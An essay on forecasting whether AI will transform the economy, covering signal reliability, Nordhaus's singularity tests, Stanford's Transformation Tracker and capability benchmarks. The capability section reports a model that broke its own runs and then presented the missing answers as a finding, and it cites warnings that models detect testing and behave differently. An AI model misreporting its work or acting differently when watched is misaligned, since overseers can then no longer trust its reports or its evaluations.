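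*When Media Are New* observes that few detailed accounts of failed media products exist, partly because the people responsible try to hide the evidence. The satellite telephone is one exception. In 1998 Wall Street analysts expected 30 million subscribers by 2006, but there were only about half a million.

*What's Behind Technological Hype?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2019) concludes that patents, papers, share prices and venture capital are poor indicators of innovation. One of its examples is nanotechnology, which the US National Science Foundation expected to be worth $1 trillion by 2015. The market for nanotechnology's two most celebrated materials, graphene and carbon nanotubes, was below $5 billion, although the forecast covered much more than those two. But the essay also listed AI as overhyped shortly before AI use began to spread quickly, so dismissing a technology because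 its early signals are unreliable can also be a mistake.

### The ratio of true to false signals

A signal is informative only if it appears more often before transitions than before stalls. We can express this as a ratio:

ratio = share of transitions that showed the signal ÷ share of stalled technologies that showed it

Multiplying the ratio by the odds of a transition before the signal appeared gives the odds after it appeared. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the signal is worthless.

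Suppose, using invented numbers, that a signal appeared in all three transitions and in two of four stalled technologies. The ratio of those rates is 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2. If a new technology had a 20 percent chance of transforming the economy before the signal appeared, its odds were 1 to 4. The signal doubles those odds to 2 to 4, a 33 percent chance.

Even that modest gain is very uncertain. If the signal were unrelated to success and five of the seven technologies happened to show it, there would be a 29 percent chance that all three transitions were among the five. Counting computing and the internet as one transition raises that chance to 40 percent.

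The 95 percent interval is 29 to 100 percent for the first share and 7 to 93 percent for the second. Combining the extremes gives a ratio from about 0.3 to 15, so the technology's chance of success after the signal could be as low as 7 percent or as high as 79 percent. With ten times as many cases and the same shares, the ratio would lie between about 1.3 and 3, but there have not been 30 transitions to study.

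The ratio also depends on how we classify each case. If one of the stalled technologies that lacked the signal eventually succeeded, the ratio would fall from 2 to about 1.1.

Adding more signals helps less than it seems. Three independent signals with a ratio of 2 each would have a combined ratio of 8. But in 1987 the papers, the funding and the companies' plans were all responses to the same discovery, so anyone who counted them as independent would have been far too confident.

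### Which signals separated the two groups

The next table compares the two stalled technologies with the three transitions.

| Signal | Nuclear power | Superconductors | Electricity, computing and the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge in patents or papers | Unclear | Yes | Yes, mostly after arrival |
| Heavy early investment | Yes | Yes, in research | Yes |
| Fast growth in early use | Yes | No | Yes |
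| Confident forecasts of wide use | Yes | Yes | Yes for the internet |
| Continued fall in price | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Heavy use in unrelated sectors | No | No | Yes |

A continued fall in price together with heavy use in unrelated sectors best distinguished the technologies that spread from those that stalled. Nuclear power showed neither, and superconductors lacked heavy use in unrelated sectors. Investment and forecasts did not distinguish the two groups at all, and they misled investors in videotex and in the telecom boom.

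The number of sectors using a technology is not enough to show that it will spread widely. Power grids, mobile phone networks and research laboratories all use superconductors, but each for a narrow purpose. Jovanovic and Rousseau's one-percent threshold would exclude such niches, although the data needed to apply it become available late.

General-purpose technologies are defined partly by their spread across sectors, so this signal was bound to separate the groups to some extent. Even when prices also fall, spread across sectors does not guarantee faster productivity growth, as lasers show.

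We chose this pair of signals after seeing which technologies succeeded. If six signals had no predictive value and each appeared in any given technology half the time, there would still be a 17 percent chance that at least one of them appeared in all three transitions and in neither stalled case. A fair test would apply the pair to technologies we didn't use to choose it.

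## Monitoring transformative AI

Economists who monitor AI mostly watch for later changes (faster growth, a different mix of capital, and a smaller share of income for workers) rather than early signals such as falling prices.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) asked whether progress in computing and AI could push the economy past a point after which growth keeps speeding up. He called this point a singularity and proposed six tests of whether it is close. In a 2017 draft of the paper, he applied the tests to American data ending in about 2015.

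The tests come from a growth model whose most important quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace labour with capital. If this elasticity is 1.25, a 10 percent fall in the price of capital relative to wages leads firms to use about 12.5 percent more capital per worker, so capital's share of their costs rises. If it is 0.5, they use only about 5 percent more, and capital's share falls.

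Capital's share matters because it determines how much better machines add to growth:

output growth = capital's share × growth in effective capital + labour's share × growth in hours worked

Effective capital counts one machine that does the work of two as two machines. Suppose it grows by 10 percent a year while hours worked stay constant. Output grows by 4 percent a year if capital's share is 40 percent, and by 8 percent if it is 80 percent. Firms can invest part of the extra output in more machines, so effective capital also starts to grow faster.

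Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.25 and technology that made capital 10 percent more effective each year. Growth accelerated sharply after about 70 years. Wages also rose rapidly, although workers received a shrinking share of income. With an elasticity below 1, growth slows because labour limits output.

| Test | Reasoning | Result in the 2017 draft |
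|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Otherwise labour limits growth | Unclear, close to 1 |
| Productivity growth rising | It follows directly from faster growth | No |
| Capital's share of income rising | Machines replace paid work | Yes, by about 0.5 points a year since 2000 |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | Machines help to make more machines | No |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Firms buy the capital that improves fastest | Yes, but slowly |
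| Productivity gains missing from the statistics | Unmeasured gains in computing should raise productivity in industries that use computers | No |

In the simulation, growth passed 20 percent a year when capital's share of income reached 80 percent. Nordhaus calculated that if the share kept rising at its recent pace, it would reach that level in about 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to dominate the capital stock, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

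This was a reasonable reading of the data at the time, but the long waits come from straight-line projections, which are unreliable for a process that is supposed to accelerate. In an online discussion of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter also objected that the tests use a small amount of fairly recent data. The data ends several years before the first widely used language models.

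### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab based its Transformation Tracker partly on these tests. It kept the ones on productivity growth, capital's share and information capital, but dropped the one on the elasticity of substitution because economists struggle to estimate it consistently and promptly.

The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output as a signal because AI could move it in either direction. Firms might first accumulate machines that add little output, which would raise the ratio. Later, each machine might produce so much more that the ratio would fall.

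Unmeasured productivity gains were also too hard to track, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab plans to add them using surveys that ask people how much money they would accept to give up a product. In these surveys, the average value users place on generative AI rose over the eight months to March 2026, then fell slightly by July.

The lab then added other indicators, for a total of 12. The table shows their readings on 1 July 2026.

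| Indicator | Evidence of transformation |
|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | Strong |
| Software and research as a share of business fixed assets | Strong |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and research | Mild |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild |
| Output growth | Neutral |
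| Growth in total factor productivity | Neutral |
| Growth in labour productivity | Neutral |
| Capital's share along the electronics supply chain | Neutral |
| Highest such share in any industry | Neutral |
| Growth in primary energy consumption | Neutral |

The two supply-chain indicators measure how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital, including owners of the firms that supplied its parts and materials. If the share for electronics reached 100 percent, machines would be making more machines without any paid labour. The electronics share has been flat or falling slightly.

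To classify each indicator, the lab follows these steps:

1. Fit a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. The model allows for deviations from the trend that last several periods, as booms and slumps do.
2. Simulate many alternative histories from this model and fit a new trend to each, to allow for error in the original trend.
3. Simulate values after 2019 on the assumption that the trend stopped in 2010 and stayed flat.
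4. Compare the indicator's average over the latest year with the range of simulated values.

A reading at or above the 80th percentile of that range counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and one at or above the 95th counts as strong evidence. A reading at or below the 20th percentile counts as evidence against one.

In July, the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation", and it repeated this conclusion in a later edition of its overview. The lab updates the tracker monthly.

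Economists disagree about which way some of these indicators should move. The lab treats higher real interest rates as a sign of transformation, but Nordhaus's 2017 draft suggests that rates would fall to zero as superintelligent machines accumulated.

### Twelve chances of a false alarm

If nothing had changed and the trends were flat, each of the 12 indicators would have a 20 percent chance of reaching the 80th percentile, so on average about 2.4 would reach it by chance. Six did, and none fell to the 20th percentile or below. If the indicators were also independent, six or more would reach the 80th percentile only 2 percent of the time.

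The two strong readings are less surprising given that there are 12 indicators. By chance, an average of 0.6 of the 12 would reach the 95th percentile, and two or more would do so 12 percent of the time.

But the indicators are not independent. Three of the six that passed come from the same official estimates of the capital stock. A rise in software investment can raise two of them, and a data centre adds both information-processing equipment and demand for electricity. The next table shows how much this could matter, assuming indicators in the same group always move together.

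| How the 12 indicators move | Chance that six or more pass, percent |
|---|---|
| All independently | 2 |
| In six pairs | 10 |
| In four groups of three | 18 |

Trends that began before AI are a bigger problem. Suppose an indicator has risen by half a point a year since 1997 and typically strays from its trend by two points. By 2026 it is eight points above its 2010 level, or four times its usual variation. The lab's method would count this as strong evidence even though the trend had not changed. The indicator would have passed the 95th percentile in about 2017, five years before ChatGPT.

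Both strong readings in July are of this kind, since the lab describes each as continuing a historical upward trend. Four of the other ten indicators passed the 80th percentile, but at least four would do so by chance 12 percent of the time even if all ten were independent.

The lab chose the flat baseline so that the persistence of an old trend would count as evidence. This makes sense for learning whether the economy is moving towards one in which machines do most of the work, whatever the cause, but it is much less suitable for detecting the effect of AI. The lab could publish a second reading that compares each indicator with its old trend, extended to the present. An indicator that was high on both readings would show that something had changed since 2019.

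### Capital's share of income

If AI replaces paid work, the owners of machines, software and buildings should receive a larger share of income, and workers a smaller one. But the current rise in capital's share started long before generative AI. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the low as coming before the AI boom has begun. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the recent productivity gains also predate AI. Carollo and colleagues likewise attribute the recent pickup in productivity mainly to causes older than generative AI.

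Capital's share is also hard to measure. Nordhaus counted all income other than employees' compensation as capital income, so his measure includes the earnings of self-employed people and money that only replaces worn-out equipment. Some economists he cites think measurement problems or housing explain much of the rise.

A large effect of AI would still stand out. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI developer Anthropic's research institute, models three scenarios for 2030. In the most extreme, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work, GDP grows by 15 percent a year and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Spread over four years, the fall in labour's share would be almost four percentage points a year, about eight times the recent pace.

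In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. Nobody could reliably separate changes that small from ordinary variation. Capital's share could therefore help confirm an extreme transformation within a year or two, but it would be of little use in detecting a modest one.

The extreme scenario also shows the danger of waiting for capital's share to reach Nordhaus's 80 percent threshold, because growth reaches 15 percent when that share is only about 55 percent.

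### A design based on the historical record

The Stanford lab's tracker uses direct measures of economic impact because the lab considers leading indicators more speculative. The tracker should therefore be late to show a transformation. Productivity growth rose about 25 years after electricity and computing arrived, and a similar tracker in 1990 would probably have shown computers and software becoming a larger share of the capital stock while productivity growth looked ordinary. The neutral readings for growth are good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but weak evidence about whether it will in the next ten years.

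A fuller monitoring system would use different signals for different purposes.

| Purpose | Signals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direction: is AI becoming a general-purpose technology? | Quality-adjusted prices, use in unrelated sectors | They can move decades before the gains |
| Timing: how far has it spread? | Share of workers using AI, share of work hours it assists, whole tasks handed over to it | Early figures fit very different ceilings |
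| Confirmation: has it changed the economy? | Productivity growth over several years, capital's share of income | They move late, and revisions can be large |

Those who run a monitoring system should save every series as first published, so that they can test their rules on the data available at the time. When a survey's wording has to change, they should ask both the old and new questions for several rounds to avoid breaks like the one in the Census Bureau's series on AI use.

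Because payroll records are slow to show new kinds of work, Esposito and Zhang propose ways to measure it sooner.

Thresholds are most useful when people set them before seeing the data. With 12 independent indicators, the chance that at least one reaches the 95th percentile in a given reading is 46 percent. Over five independent yearly readings, that chance rises to 95 percent. A cut-off at about the 99.6th percentile would reduce the chance of any false alarm in one reading to 5 percent, but it would also miss many real changes.

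Requiring a combination of signals is usually better. For example, an agency could announce now that it will treat a transformation as confirmed only if both productivity growth stays two percentage points above its earlier average for two years and AI assists at least a quarter of work hours. The second condition would help rule out a productivity boom with some other cause.

Sarma and colleagues also recommend setting triggers in advance and using several imperfect indicators together. One of their triggers is an AI system that can complete a software project of several weeks on its own. They add that annual assessments would be too slow if AI advances quickly.

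The right threshold also depends on the decision. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in ineffective policies, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm. If a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage in a transformation, it is worth taking once the probability of that transformation passes 5 percent. Governments can therefore take cheap, reversible steps on early signals and wait for stronger evidence before taking expensive ones.

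### How far the historical analogy holds

AI could spread faster than electricity or computing because most of its users already own the phones and computers they need, and the networks already exist. Bengio and colleagues report that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer, and that the leading systems had at least 700 million weekly users by early 2026. In some countries, more than half the population used AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10 percent.

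Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, AI can help with its own adoption, for example by writing the software that connects a model to a firm's records.

The strongest reason to expect a break with history is that AI could speed up its own improvement. In a growth model that Nordhaus discusses, a fixed share of output pays for research, and the number of discoveries each year is proportional to research spending raised to a power, β. Doubling knowledge doubles output and therefore research spending. If β is 1.2, yearly discoveries then rise about 2.3-fold, more than knowledge did, so the growth rate rises by 15 percent. If β is 0.8, discoveries rise only 1.7-fold and the growth rate falls by 13 percent.

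Nordhaus saw no sign in the productivity data that research had such increasing returns. AI could change this by doing the work of scarce researchers, but probably only under demanding conditions. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites work by Tom Davidson on the conditions needed for automated AI research to produce explosive growth, and by Philippe Aghion and colleagues on how bottlenecks could prevent it.

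*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes Daron Acemoglu's 2024 doubt that AI could keep improving itself if it learned only by imitating examples of human work. There is less reason for that doubt now, because developers increasingly improve models after their initial training, using methods that do not all depend on human examples.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton who describe AI as a "normal technology", argue that its effects will still take decades. They think people and institutions limit the speed of change more than the technology does, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators are cautious. Their argument has some support, since AI assists only about 6 percent of work hours in the United States and much physical work remains hard to automate.

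Even very capable AI would have a limited effect while some essential work still needed people. If AI did half of the work in every job instantly and the other half took as long as before, output per worker would only double. In Nordhaus's example of an aircraft, going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the limit altogether. Productivity growth could therefore stay modest for years and then rise abruptly once AI no longer needed human help, which did not happen with electricity or computing.

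The analogy between AI and these earlier technologies is strongest for the time firms need to reorganise and regulators need to adapt, and weakest for the time users need to get connected. The 25-year gap between a technology's arrival and faster productivity growth is therefore probably too long for AI. The order of events, in which use spreads before productivity growth rises, is a better guide, but rapid progress inside AI laboratories could change that order too.

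### Capability tests

Researchers can test directly how well AI does human work. Electricity had no counterpart to this signal, and early computers could do too few kinds of work for such tests to be very informative.

Most tests are benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions and tasks. Epoch AI combines many of them into one index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives index scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, the Claude model led by 167 to 164.

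To see how such scores relate to real jobs, Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, each met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

Hong and colleagues stress that work of this quality still fails, because a person has to find and fix the mistakes. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answer length so tightly that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models being tested.

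A second comparison in November 2026 included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its benchmark index. A top benchmark score therefore does not show that a model can do a job without help. However, the tasks came from only one organisation, and the models might do better or worse at another's.

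Hong and colleagues give three reasons for the gap between benchmark results and real work. Researchers often design benchmarks to compare new models with older ones rather than with people. They favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. Sarma and colleagues add that top models often approach the maximum score on leading benchmarks within two years. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in real use.

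Average scores can also hide how close AI is to replacing a person on a task. Suppose a task has ten independent requirements, all of which must be met. A model that meets each one 90 percent of the time produces fully acceptable work in only 35 percent of attempts. If it meets each one 99 percent of the time, its average score rises by just nine points, but the share of fully acceptable work rises to 90 percent.

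The share of tasks that people can hand to AI without correcting the results is therefore a better signal of coming economic effects. Epoch AI has already found one such task, making basic charts. It removed this task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate this step.

### AI use inside laboratories

Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant early signal of a sudden jump in capabilities. Public statistics hardly capture this automation. If the leading AI laboratories employed 20,000 of roughly 160 million American workers, a survey of 3,500 workers would include, on average, less than one of their employees. Price data exclude models that the laboratories use but do not sell.

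The laboratories could measure this use, but the time a typical project takes from start to finish would be more informative than the share of code written by AI. Suppose coding takes 30 percent of researchers' time and AI starts to do all of it instantly. AI's share of the code would be 100 percent, but research would go only about 1.4 times as fast. A shortage of computing power for experiments could reduce that gain.

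Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters who expect slow progress should reconsider once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. This threshold would be useful only if laboratories agreed on what "substantially automated" means and recorded it in the same way.

Laboratories also have reasons not to share the results. If only one laboratory published its figures, it might help competitors or attract regulators. A laboratory that wanted to impress investors might exaggerate. Sarma and colleagues propose that the industry agree on common measures, or that governments arrange for companies to share the data. Outside auditors could check the figures against project records. Without such data, outsiders would have to infer the pace of internal research from released models, which may appear months after the laboratories start using them.
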